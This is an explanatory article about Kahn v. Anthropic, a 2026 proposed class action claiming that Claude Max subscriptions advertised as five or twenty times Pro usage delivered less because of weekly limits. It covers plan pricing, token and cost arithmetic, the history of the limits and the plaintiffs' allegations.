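# Kahn v. Anthropic: the lawsuit over Claude Max usage limits

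## What did Claude Max subscribers buy, and how do the usage limits work?

*Kahn v. Anthropic* is a lawsuit over how much usage subscribers to Claude, an AI system, got for their money. Karl Kahn, a subscriber from Washington, D.C., filed it in the federal court in San Francisco on 14 June 2026. In this proposed class action, Kahn wants to sue on behalf of everyone in the United States who bought a Max 5x or Max 20x subscription through Claude's website or desktop app since 9 April 2025, but no judge has yet approved that. Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) mainly alleges that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, advertised the two plans as giving five and twenty times the usage of its cheaper Pro plan but delivered much less over a week or a month. Anthropic answers that the multiples describe usage in each five-hour session. On 6 November 2026, a magistrate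 judge dismissed some of the claims, gave Kahn permission to rewrite them, and let the case proceed.

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code in reply to written instructions. It launched Claude in March 2023. Most people use Claude through a chat window, where they ask questions or have it draft and edit text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a programmer's terminal (the window for typed commands). Given a single instruction, it can open and change a software project's files, run the tests and try again, over many steps. Kahn first subscribed partly to use Claude Code.

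### The plans and their prices

When Kahn sued, Anthropic offered individuals a free version of Claude and three paid plans. It had sold Pro since September 2023 and both sizes of Max since April 2025.

| Plan | Monthly price, June 2026 | Claude Code | Usage, as Anthropic described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | A session limit that varies with demand |
| Pro | $20, or $17 with a year paid up front | Yes | At least 5 times Free per session at peak hours |
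| Max 5x | $100 | Yes | "5x more usage than Pro" |
| Max 20x | $200 | Yes | "20x more usage than Pro" |

Anthropic described each paid plan's usage as a multiple of a cheaper plan's, starting from a free allowance that varied. Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage*, as it stood in November 2025, said the number of free messages depended on demand. In September 2025, its *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* described Pro as offering "at least five times" the free usage, and Benzinga's *Lawsuit Claims Anthropic Misled Users on Claude Usage Limits* found that wording still on the company's site in June 2026. Anthropic described Max, in turn, as a multiple of Pro.

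Anthropic gave one rough absolute figure for each plan. In the December 2025 version of *About Claude's Max Plan Usage*, it told subscribers to expect at least 225 messages every five hours on Max 5x and at least 900 on Max 20x, if their conversations were fairly short and they used one of the less demanding models. Dividing these figures by 5 and 20 gives 45 messages in both cases, so they imply the same Pro baseline and match the advertised multiples over a five-hour period.

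The same help page described the multiples as "5x more usage per session than Pro" and "20x more usage per session than Pro". The pricing page that Anthropic showed to buyers around May 2026, just before the suit, had a shorter line, "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro", which didn't specify a time period. Much of the lawsuit is about which period a buyer would have assumed.

The May 2026 pricing page also listed higher output limits, early access to new features and priority at busy times among Max's benefits. Max did not allow longer conversations, at least in December 2025, when the amount of text Claude could work with in one chat was the same on every plan. But the main selling point was the usage multiple, which Anthropic also presented as a saving. Kahn reproduces a checkout screen that marks the 20x plan "Save 50%". At $100 for five times Pro's usage, a subscriber pays $20 for each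 amount of usage equal to Pro's, the same as on Pro itself. At $200 for twenty times Pro's usage, the same amount costs $10. The buyer saves the full 50% only if the plan provides all twenty times Pro's usage, and saves less if it provides less.

### Tokens, and why requests differ so much in size

Messages are a poor measure of usage, because one message can take thousands of times as much computing as another. A better unit is the token, the piece of text that a language model handles at each step, which is either a short word or part of a longer one. The model has to do some computation for every token in its input and output. A one-line question and answer might total fifty tokens. A request to find a fault in a large program might total several hundred thousand, because the model has to process the relevant files before it can answer.

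According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices*, how much of the allowance a request uses depends on factors including the length of the message and any attached files, the length of the conversation so far, the use of tools such as web search, the choice of model, the effort level (a setting for how thoroughly the model works on a reply) and whether the task has many steps. Anthropic gives no weights for these factors, so a subscriber can't calculate from the page how much of the allowance a request will take.

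Conversation length is the least obvious factor in usage. A language model retains nothing between messages, so the software normally sends the earlier conversation through the model again each time. If every exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the first message involves 1,000 tokens and the twentieth involves 20,000. The whole conversation then uses 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for twenty separate chats. Anthropic reduces this effect through caching, which keeps recently processed material ready for reuse and counts it for less. The discount on documents stored in a project lapses after a period of inactivity, so the first message after a long break counts them in full again.

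The choice of model matters because Anthropic's models have different prices per token. At the time of the suit, Claude Code offered Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, with Opus the most expensive to run. In July 2025 emails that Kahn quotes, Anthropic told Max subscribers to expect far fewer weekly hours with Opus 4 than with Sonnet 4.

Those emails also listed three things that use up an allowance fastest in coding work. The first is a large codebase, the full set of files that make up a program, because the agent usually has to read more of it before it can safely change anything. The second is auto-accept mode, a setting that lets Claude Code make edits without stopping for approval and so do more work in an hour. The third is running several copies of Claude Code in parallel, since four agents working for one hour use roughly as much as one agent working for four. So on the same $200 plan, someone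 who asks a few dozen short questions a day may never see a limit, while someone running several agents on a large program may reach one in a morning.

### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

At the time of the suit, paid plans had two kinds of usage limit, and subscribers had to stay under both. Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits* described them in late October 2026 as a session limit that resets every five hours and limits that reset weekly. All use of the chat window, the desktop app and Claude Code counts toward the same limits.

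The first usage limit on Max applied to each session. When the plan went on sale in April 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* defined a session as a five-hour period that starts with the subscriber's first message. One session can include many conversations, and it keeps running while the subscriber is away from the computer. If someone sends a first message at 9:00, the session lasts until 14:00. If they reach the limit by 11:00, they wait three hours for it to reset in full. If they have used only a tenth of it by 14:00, the rest does not carry over.

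The same requests also count toward a second, larger weekly limit. Anthropic added it in August 2025, citing capacity and fair access among its reasons for such caps. By November 2026 Anthropic was assigning each account a fixed weekly reset time, regardless of when the subscription began. A subscriber who reaches the weekly limit on the fourth day is locked out until the reset, even if they have used none of their current five-hour limit.

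A week has 168 hours, enough for 33 complete five-hour sessions, so a weekly limit at least 33 times the session limit would hardly ever matter. The lower the weekly limit is relative to the session limit, the fewer sessions a subscriber can use in full. This ratio need not be the same on every plan.

### Twenty times the session, four times the week

In a hypothetical example, a Small plan has a limit of 10 units per session and 100 per week, and a Large plan has a limit of 200 units per session and 400 per week. Large allows twenty times as much use as Small per session but only four times as much per week, because Small's weekly limit covers ten full sessions and Large's covers two.

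What a customer gains by moving from Small to Large then depends on how often they work at full stretch:

| Sessions used to the full in a week | Units on Small | Units on Large | Large compared with Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 20 times |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 20 times |
| 4 | 40 | 400 | 10 times |
| 10 | 100 | 400 | 4 times |

Large gives twenty times as much use as Small to someone who has one or two very heavy afternoons a week, but four times as much to someone who works hard every day, because two intense sessions use up the week's allowance. A customer not shown in the table needed 15 units a session and kept hitting Small's limit of 10. Large is more than enough for that customer, who would never notice the difference between four times and twenty times.

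Large therefore provides "twenty times the usage" per session, but not per week. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (2026) identified the same gap as the central issue in a second suit, filed that September: the advertised multiple refers to the five-hour window, but a weekly limit also applies.

Anthropic has since begun to publish each Max plan's weekly usage as a multiple of Pro's. At the end of October 2026 it renamed Max 5x as Max and Max 20x as Ultra, and EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that neither the prices nor the weekly allowances changed. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* listed Max at five times Pro's usage "every 5 hours and every week", and Ultra at ten times Pro's usage every week, with no five-hour limit for Ultra accounts Anthropic has verified.

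Together, these imply that the plan sold as 20x provided about ten times Pro's weekly allowance by the time of the renaming. They don't show what it provided when Kahn bought it in April 2026, because Anthropic reserves the right to adjust the limits at its discretion and could have changed them in between. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, the newer plans also have a weekly limit that Kahn's did not, which applies only to Fable, a more recent model.

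### What subscribers can see

Subscribers can see how much usage they have left on the Usage page in Claude's settings. In November 2026, the page had one progress bar for the current session, with the time remaining, and others for the weekly limits, with the time of the next reset. UT Dallas' *How to Check Your Claude Usage*, a 2026 guide for the university's users, shows similar bars on an institutional account.

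Kahn complains that Anthropic's usage bars show what percentage of the weekly limit a subscriber has used, but not how many tokens, hours or queries that represents. Half of a Pro allowance and half of a Max 20x allowance therefore look identical on the screen, and someone who upgrades can't tell from the bars how much larger the new allowance is. Some people used outside tools to get a count. One subscriber whom Kahn quotes used ccusage, which adds up tokens from the records Claude Code leaves on the user's computer.

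Subscribers can still use the percentages to estimate how many full sessions fit into a week, by using up one session and seeing how far the weekly bar moves. On the imaginary Small plan the bar would move by 10 percent, and on Large by 50 percent. Someone who had been on both plans, and who trusted that Large's session limit was twenty times Small's, could then work out that Large's weekly limit was 4 times Small's (20 × 10 ÷ 50). The method needs readings from both plans on similar work, and it fails if Anthropic changed either limit between the two readings.

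### What happens at a limit

The cheapest option for a subscriber who hits a limit is to wait. The wait is always under five hours after a session limit, but it can be several days after a weekly limit, which is more disruptive for someone in the middle of a project. By November 2026, some subscribers also had a "limit reset", which refills a session or weekly allowance early. A subscriber can also upgrade, and the new plan's limits apply immediately. Upgrading didn't help Max 20x subscribers in June 2026, because they already had the largest plan for individuals.

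The remaining option is to pay for more usage through what Anthropic now calls usage credits. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, the subscriber turns the feature on, pays in advance, and can set a monthly spending cap or let the balance refill automatically. Once the subscriber reaches a plan limit, further requests are charged at standard API rates, on top of the subscription. The API, or application programming interface, is how software developers connect their own programs to Claude, and Anthropic charges for it by the token, with a different price for each model.

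When Anthropic announced the weekly limits in July 2025, it told Max 20x subscribers by email that they could buy more usage at API rates after reaching a weekly limit. For subscribers who buy more, a smaller weekly allowance than expected means a larger bill. Buying credits does not change when the session and weekly limits reset.

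## Why does Anthropic limit use, and how have the limits changed?

A Max subscriber pays the same amount every month, but Anthropic's costs rise with every token that subscriber uses. A flat price can still work if light users pay enough above their own costs to cover the heavy users. Suppose ten people each pay $200 a month. Nine of them cost the provider $100 each, and the tenth costs $3,600. The provider takes in $2,000 and spends $4,500. If it limits each person to usage that costs it $1,000, it spends $1,900. The limit affects only the tenth person, who still gets five times what they paid for.

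People who only chat with Claude rarely use it as much as the tenth subscriber, because they have to read each answer before asking for the next. A coding agent can keep working with nobody watching.

### A month of agent work at API prices

Anthropic's API prices give a rough measure of what heavy use is worth. When Claude Opus 5.5 was released on 22 September 2026, a million tokens cost $4 as input and $20 as output (Vonk, 2026). Writing a million tokens to the cache cost $5, and reading them back cost $0.20.

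An agent might need to keep 150,000 tokens of files and earlier conversation in its context. At each step, it would read all of that from the cache, add 2,000 new tokens (its own last reply and the result of the last command) and write 500 tokens of output.

| Part of one step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the conversation from the cache | 150,000 | $0.20 | $0.03 |
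| Adding new material to the cache | 2,000 | $5.00 | $0.01 |
| Writing output | 500 | $20.00 | $0.01 |
| Whole step | | | $0.05 |

At 100 steps an hour, the agent's usage would cost $5 an hour at API prices. A developer who runs it eight hours a day for 20 working days would use $800 worth in a month, four times the price of the $200 plan. Running it day and night for 30 days would cost $3,600. At these rates, $200 would pay for 40 hours, about one working week.

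The size and number of steps are assumptions, but the result fits what Anthropic has published. Cache reads make up 60 percent of the cost in this example, and Vonk reports that Anthropic said they make up most of the cost of agent work. In its August 2026 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic put the average cost across its business customers at about $13 per developer per active day, with 90 percent of users below $30. The example's $40 a day is therefore heavy use, but not extraordinary. API prices include any margin Anthropic earns, so the example shows what the subscriber would have paid at those prices, and Anthropic's own cost may be much lower.

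The total could easily be higher. According to the same documentation, a team of agents uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when its members plan before acting. The cost also depends on the model. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gave Fable 5.2's prices on 9 November as $8 for input and $40 for output, twice those of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, half the price of Opus 5.5.

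The Next Web (2026) estimated that a full day of autonomous work with OpenClaw, a third-party program that can run Claude as a personal assistant, costs $1,000 to $5,000 through the API. The agent in the example would use only $120 worth in 24 hours. But if it reused nothing from the cache, it would pay the full input price at every step, and its daily total would be nearly $1,500. So the lower end of the estimate is plausible for a program that caches badly or runs many agents at once.

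Average use has also grown. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day and roughly $50 to $60 a month. By August 2026, the monthly figure was $150 to $250. At API prices, a typical business user's Claude Code usage then cost about as much as a Max 20x subscription.

Capacity is a separate problem from cost. Anthropic has a fixed number of computers at any given moment, and if too many subscribers start large jobs at once, everyone waits. A session limit reduces these bursts, but a subscriber can still use up every session, day and night. A weekly limit prevents that and also caps what one subscriber can cost Anthropic.

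### From the launch of Max to the weekly limits

Anthropic launched Max on 9 April 2025. In a post on X that TestingCatalog reproduced, it offered "5x or 20x more usage compared to our Pro plan". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts $200-per-Month Subscription to Claude AI Model* quoted a longer announcement that offered "up to 20x higher usage limits". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025) described the $100 option as five times as many queries as Pro. None of these descriptions gave a time period for these multiples. The period doesn't matter if a plan limits only each session, because twenty times the session limit also allows twenty times the weekly use.

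That stopped being true once Anthropic added a weekly limit, which it announced on 28 July 2025, to take effect on 28 August. *Claude Code weekly rate limits* (thebestmoshe, 2025), a post on the forum Hacker News, reproduces an email Anthropic sent to subscribers. The email said that some people were sharing accounts or reselling access, against Anthropic's rules, that others were running Claude in the background around the clock, and that both were straining capacity for everyone. Anthropic added in a post on X, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that a few cases were very costly, and that one person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of usage. In the example above, three agents running nonstop would pass $10,000 in a month.

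The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* reported that Anthropic would set two weekly caps, one for all models combined and another for Opus 4, which was then the most expensive model.

Anthropic estimated that the new limits would affect fewer than 5 percent of Pro and Max subscribers combined, so the estimate doesn't show what share of Max 20x subscribers would be affected. If only 2 percent of subscribers had Max 20x, the $200 plan, all of them could have hit the weekly limit and the estimate would still have been correct. Anthropic also based the estimate on usage at the time, before a year in which the average cost per developer more than doubled. VentureBeat reported that many developers immediately objected that the company was punishing a large group for what a few people did.

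Anthropic changed some of its advertising at about the same time. In June 2025, its sales page for Max, *Where builders push boundaries*, offered "up to 20x more usage than Pro". By 29 July, the day after the announcement, Anthropic had added "per session" to that line and a note that further usage limits applied. But in November 2025, Anthropic's *How much does the Max plan cost?* still described Max 20x as providing "20 times more usage than the Pro plan".

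### The changes of 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic tried to move usage away from its busiest hours. According to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, subscribers had twice the usual five-hour allowance from 13 to 28 March outside peak hours, which were 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. On 26 March, Anthropic also made the same work use up the five-hour allowance faster during peak hours, but left the weekly limits unchanged.

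Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, announced the peak-hour rule on X and attributed it to growing demand. Shihipar expected about 7 percent of users to hit session limits they would not have hit before. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Pro subscribers would feel it most and that the share on Max 20x was only about 2 percent. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* criticised Anthropic for publicising the temporary increase through its official account but announcing the reduction through an employee's posts, which many subscribers would never see.

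The next restriction, from 4 April, stopped subscribers from using their plan's allowance through third-party tools such as OpenClaw and required them to pay separately for that use. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, Anthropic said the tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". The Decoder reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on X that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for such patterns of use. The restriction also favoured Anthropic's own products, since Claude Code could still draw on the subscription. OpenClaw's founders accused Anthropic of locking out open-source software. Hoodline's *SF AI Darling Anthropic Slammed With Class Action Over 'Max' Hype* (2026) reports secondhand that Anthropic moved automated agent work to a separate pool of metered credits in mid-June.

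New computing capacity allowed Anthropic to loosen the limits in May. Anthropic announced on 6 May, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, that it would take over all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 220,000 processors, within the month. That day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans and ended Claude Code's peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max. It also listed larger deals that would take longer to add capacity, including one with Google and Broadcom due to start delivering in 2027.

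The May announcement did not raise the weekly limits. A week later, Anthropic temporarily raised them by 50 percent for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* gave an end date of 19 July. The company extended this to 19 August in *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), and to 31 August in a later version. Saini (2026) reported in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that a permanent 25 percent increase would start on 14 September.

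These changes gave subscribers more total usage but made the weekly limit easier to reach. The table below applies them to an imaginary plan that began with 10 units per session and 100 per week. It assumes that Anthropic measured the September increase from the ordinary weekly limit.

| Period in 2026 | Units per session | Units per week | Full sessions in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 May, outside peak hours | 10 | 100 | 10 |
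| 6 to 12 May | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 13 May to 31 August | 20 | 150 | 7.5 |
| From 14 September | 20 | 125 | 6.25 |

By autumn, someone on this plan could do 25 percent more work in a week than in April, but would be locked out after about six full sessions instead of ten. The weekly limit therefore mattered to more people.

Each increase to the weekly limits raised Pro and Max by the same percentage, so the ratio between the two plans did not change. Anthropic published figures in the autumn that gave Max 20x ten times Pro's weekly allowance. Unless the company also made changes it did not announce, the ratio was probably about the same in the spring.

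Anthropic also restricted its most demanding model, Fable 5, which it released in June. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit* reported that some subscribers complained the model emptied their allowances much faster than earlier models had. By July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until a date that Anthropic kept postponing. Willison (2026) recalled that the company's original reason was to see how much demand there was and how much computing capacity it would have before committing to more.

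### The plans since the lawsuit

Anthropic did not change the prices of the Max plans between June and December 2026, and it kept the disputed wording for at least two months after Kahn sued. On 22 August, ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a page that tracks changes to AI companies' prices, recorded the same offer buyers had seen in May: "5x or 20x more usage than Pro", with a short note that usage limits applied.

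The wording changed with the renaming on 30 October, a week before the court's ruling. Anthropic moved existing Max 20x subscribers to Ultra automatically. 林 (2026) reported from Taiwan, in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, that the company uses signals such as account history and payment records to decide which Ultra accounts are free of the five-hour limit. It does this to guard against fraud and abuse, and keeps a temporary limit on accounts that have not yet passed. EconoTimes reported that most existing subscribers qualified at once and that newer accounts might have to wait.

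At the end of November, Anthropic's pricing page listed weekly usage of five times Pro's for Max and ten times Pro's for Ultra. At those rates, both plans cost $20 for each multiple of Pro's usage, so the half-price saving that Anthropic had advertised for the 20x plan does not appear in the weekly figures. Ultra subscribers instead get a larger total and can use it without five-hour breaks.

The plans had also gained monthly API credits for building software on Anthropic's platform, worth $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra. Max included Fable for up to half of the weekly limit, while Pro subscribers had to buy usage credits for it. Anthropic kept its right to adjust the limits and, according to its November help page for Max, could also set monthly caps and limits on particular models or features.

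The timing does not show that the lawsuit caused the new wording. Competition may explain at least part of the change. *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”*, an article by 梦瑶 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that a rival had doubled its Plus subscribers' allowance the day before the change.

### How OpenAI and Google state their limits

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, has also used time windows. In March 2026, TechRadar described ChatGPT as having a daily message limit. By July, OpenAI had a five-hour limit on its Plus, Business and Pro plans. On 12 July, after two days of heavy demand, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced that the company was temporarily removing the five-hour limit. Sottiaux also promised to reset everyone's usage and to make the new GPT-5.6 Sol model use less of the allowance for the same work, though how much less was still to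 be worked out.

Willison, who quoted the announcement, thought that uncertainty over access to Fable was driving Anthropic's users to OpenAI. But OpenAI's subscribers could not plan around their limits either, because OpenAI gave no date for the return of the five-hour limit and no figure for the improvement.

Google described its plans' usage limits relative to one another. In *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, a March 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a subscriber to Google's Ultra plan quoted the terms for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google had promised the "highest, most generous quota, refreshed every five hours" and no weekly limit, but the subscriber's screen showed a wait of more than two days for the Claude models available in Antigravity. Another user then noticed that Google had changed "No weekly rate limit" to "Highest weekly rate limits". In *Pro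 Plan usage limits*, a subscriber to the cheaper Pro plan who had expected only the advertised five-hour limit complained of a seven-day lockout after about two days of normal use.

These individual complaints don't show how many of Google's customers had the same experience. But the problem resembles the one in Kahn's suit. People bought a plan based on a five-hour figure and then hit a limit that covered a longer period. A word like "highest" is also harder to test than "20x", because it is true of any top plan, even if the next plan's limit is only slightly lower.

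### Should a company sell usage as a multiple?

Multiples have a practical advantage for a company whose products and costs keep changing. In September 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model's input and output by 20 percent and the price of reading from the cache by 60 percent. A plan that promised a fixed number of tokens in August would have cost Anthropic a different amount by October, and a subscriber who switched to Fable would have cost it more. Promising a fixed number of messages would be even worse, because messages vary so much in size. With a multiple, the company can adjust every plan together and still keep its promise. When it doubled the session limits in May, a plan with five times Pro's session limit still had five times Pro's limit afterwards.

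The same flexibility puts buyers at risk. If Anthropic halved Pro's allowance, a Max subscriber would lose half of theirs too, and "5x" would still be accurate. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic's pricing page described Pro only as "more usage than Free", and Free only as "limited usage". A buyer could learn that Max provided five times Pro's usage without learning how much work either plan would cover, or how it compared with a rival's plan at the same price. Someone who has only ever had one plan also can't check the ratio.

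Anthropic now names the period, so buyers know which comparison it is making, but not the size of the allowance. Stating the allowance in dollars at API prices would be better, because it would automatically account for the model and the kind of token. Claude Code already estimates the dollar value of a session from its token counts, and Anthropic already states the API credits in its plans in dollars. The drawback for Anthropic is that whenever it cut API prices, subscribers could do more work with the same allowance, unless the company openly lowered the figure.

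## Who sued, and what do they say happened to them?

Karl Kahn has subscribed to all three of Anthropic's paid plans for individuals. He started with Pro around 23 June 2025, upgraded to Max 5x around 5 January 2026 and moved to Max 20x around 21 April. He sued less than eight weeks later.

### Kahn's three plans

Kahn says he chose Max 5x because Anthropic offered five times the usage of Pro. He used Claude Code heavily on that plan and tracked and budgeted his usage, but soon needed more for his projects. Max 20x cost twice as much and appeared to offer four times the usage he already had. He says he upgraded because of the larger allowance and the advertised 50 percent saving.

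Within weeks, Kahn was running into the weekly limit. His most specific allegation is that fully using one five-hour session could take 15 percent of the week's allowance. At that rate, the allowance would cover between six and seven full sessions, or about 33 of the week's 168 hours, and someone who used two full sessions a day would be locked out on the fourth day. Kahn says he had to stop work, ration his usage or pay for more, and that he sometimes paid.

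The 15 percent figure does not by itself show that Max 20x gave less than twenty times Pro's weekly usage, because the comparison also depends on how much of Pro's weekly limit a full Pro session used. If it used 7.5 percent, Max 20x would provide ten times as much per week as Pro, and if it used 15 percent, twenty times as much. Kahn had spent six months on Pro, but his June complaint gave no such figure for Pro or Max 5x.

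He didn't give a date for the reading either, which matters because Anthropic raised Claude Code's session limits and then its weekly limits in May. Outside peak hours, a full session that used 15 percent of the weekly limit in April would have used 30 percent after the first change and 20 percent after the second.

On monthly billing, Kahn would have paid about $800 for Max before he sued, in four payments of $100 and two of $200, minus any credit for the unused part of a month when he upgraded. He alleges that he overpaid for both plans, but says only that he "may not have" bought Max 20x at all if he had known the truth.

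Kahn may also have known about weekly limits before he bought Max. He was a Pro subscriber on 28 July 2025, when Anthropic emailed its subscribers about them, and he stayed on Pro for four months after they took effect. But he alleges that Anthropic sent subscribers the figures only for their own plan, so he couldn't have compared the plans from that email alone.

Accounts differ on what he used Claude for. Quartz (2026) reported that he started with casual personal use and later turned to heavy coding work. He says he first subscribed partly for programming and used every plan for "personal, family or household purposes", but he didn't say what he was building. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the judge wanted more detail about his personal use, which one of his claims depends on.

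### The screens before payment

Kahn reproduces the screens a customer sees when buying Max. A new customer accepts Anthropic's terms, creates an account and reaches a page headed "Plans that grow with you", which offers Max with the words "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Clicking "Get Max plan" opens a page listing both sizes of the plan with their prices and the same usage multiples. Anthropic labels the larger one "Save 50%". Further down the page, the customer enters payment details and agrees to be charged monthly until they cancel.

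Existing subscribers can upgrade from the desktop app's billing page. They click "adjust plan", see a version of the plans page without the free option, and go on to a payment page that also shows their current plan. Kahn says that for both of his upgrades he saw a page that "looked similar to" the payment pages he reproduces. He doesn't present those images as records of his own purchases in January and April.

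These screens show a monthly price, so Kahn argues that a reasonable buyer would assume the multiple applies to the whole month, or at least to a week.

Anthropic did mention limits at the bottom of the plans page, in a line that began "Usage limits apply" and then covered taxes and future price changes. Kahn followed the link in that line to a help page with tips for making an allowance last. That page linked to one about Max, where Anthropic explained that weekly limits reset after seven days. Another link led to a general page on limits, where Anthropic compared usage to a "conversation budget".

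He complains that Anthropic didn't define "session" on the Max page and described the allowance only by comparison with Pro. Earlier versions of Anthropic's help pages had been more specific.

A customer could buy Max without opening any of these help pages. Someone who followed the links would have learned after two clicks that a weekly limit existed. But they still wouldn't have learned that Max's weekly limit might be less than five or twenty times Pro's, which Kahn says he needed to know.

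### What other subscribers wrote

Kahn quotes four public complaints from subscribers, without giving names or dates. All four compare Max 20x with Max 5x, not with Pro. By the advertised multiples, Max 20x should provide four times as much usage as Max 5x.

One subscriber used the token counter ccusage to measure the difference after upgrading, and found that the new weekly allowance was 1.4 to 2.5 times the old one. This is the best evidence of the four because the subscriber counted tokens, though ccusage doesn't include work done in the chat window or on another computer.

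Another correctly calculated from the estimates Anthropic emailed in July 2025 that Max 20x came with only five to nine more hours of Opus 4 a week than Max 5x, and asked why. The estimates were 15 to 35 hours for Max 5x and 24 to 40 for Max 20x.

The other two said they had quickly used half their weekly allowance on Max 20x. One did so in less than 36 hours and thought the weekly limit felt much the same as on Max 5x. The other did so by the third day, running a single copy of Claude Code. The week before, this subscriber had worked "just as heavily" on Max 5x, and the allowance had lasted until Saturday. If Max 20x had provided four times the weekly allowance, that earlier week's work would have used only a quarter of it.

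Usage in the two weeks may have differed more than it seemed. A subscriber who has just doubled their spending might choose a more expensive model, and a larger session limit lets them do more work in an afternoon before they reach it. Kahn's lawyers chose these four complaints, so they can't show how many subscribers had the same trouble. But they do show that some buyers expected the multiple to apply to the week, and the court later quoted the last complaint as an example of subscribers' surprise.

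Kahn alleges that people reported the mismatch to Anthropic and that the company did not change its advertising. The subscriber whose Max 5x usage had lasted until Saturday also contacted support, and complained that a bot gave no useful help and ended the conversation.

### Solomon Smith

The case now has a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith. According to the court, Smith alleges that after he upgraded to Max 5x he had to "ration or postpone usage" and change how he worked.

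Having to ration usage is weak evidence that a plan provided less than advertised, because a heavy user can run out even when given the full advertised amount. Smith's complaint also concerns Max 5x, the plan with the smaller alleged shortfall. Kahn calculates that it provided 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage instead of five times. But Smith strengthens the case because the judge found his allegations of personal use sufficient for now. The claim that depends on personal use can therefore continue through him while Kahn tries to repair his own.

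### Whom they want to represent

In the June complaint, Kahn limited the proposed class to individuals, not companies, in the United States who bought either Max plan on Claude.com or through the desktop app since 9 April 2025. They could have bought Max as a first plan or as an upgrade. The class excludes people who subscribed through a phone app, as well as Anthropic's officers and directors and their immediate families.

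Kahn has to show that the class members have enough in common for one trial. Limiting the class to the website and the desktop app helps him do that, because the offer was nearly the same on both. Those are also the two routes whose screens he reproduces.

The starting date is harder to defend because weekly limits did not apply until 28 August 2025. The proposed class includes someone who bought Max 20x in April and cancelled in July, before any weekly limit could reduce the advertised multiple.

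The class includes light users, although many never reached a limit. Kahn argues that every buyer paid for an allowance and received a smaller one, whether or not they used it all. The class definition also covers people who bought Max for work, such as freelance programmers, which could be a problem for the claim that requires personal use. The court can still narrow the definition.

Kahn estimates that the class has thousands of members, about 18 percent of them in California, and says only Anthropic knows the exact number. He puts the amount in dispute at more than $5 million, the minimum for bringing this kind of class action in federal court.

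### The lawyers

Two small firms represented Kahn when he sued. Elliot Conn of Conn Law in San Francisco signed the complaint, which also lists his colleagues Colin Hector and Kira Patterson. The other firm was Vaca Daffan in Washington. Knezevich (2026), in *Ex-FTC Officials Launch Consumer Protection Firm In DC*, reported its launch on 30 March, eleven weeks before the suit.

Its founders, Monica Vaca and Kati Daffan, came from the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, as MLex's *Privacy Corner* also reported. A conference biography, *Monica Vaca*, lists Vaca as deputy director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection and says she joined the agency in 2002.

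Kahn describes his lawyers as experienced in both consumer protection and class actions. Vaca's career supports the claim about consumer protection more than the one about class actions, because the Commission sues in its own name and doesn't need a judge to approve a class. Vaca and Daffan listed no California licence, so they needed the court's permission to appear in this case.

### One case, several complaints

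Kahn sued on Sunday, 14 June 2026. Kahn's lawyers put that date on the complaint, and the court's electronic stamp matches it, since federal courts accept electronic filings at weekends. *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* (Konnath, 2026) and the Daily Journal's *Anthropic sued over claims about premium AI subscription limits* (2026) also gave Sunday. Engadget's *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits* and Gizmodo gave Monday, 15 June, and both credited the Wall Street Journal's report.

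Kahn planned from the start to amend that complaint. Under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a buyer must notify the company and wait 30 days before claiming damages. Because Kahn hadn't yet done this, he asked only for court orders and legal costs under that law, and promised to add a claim for damages once the 30 days had passed. An amended complaint reportedly followed on 20 July, 36 days after the first, which fits that plan.

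The September filing caused more confusion. On 8 September, tbreak described it as an "expanded" complaint in the existing case, but a day later Engadget reported it as a new class action.

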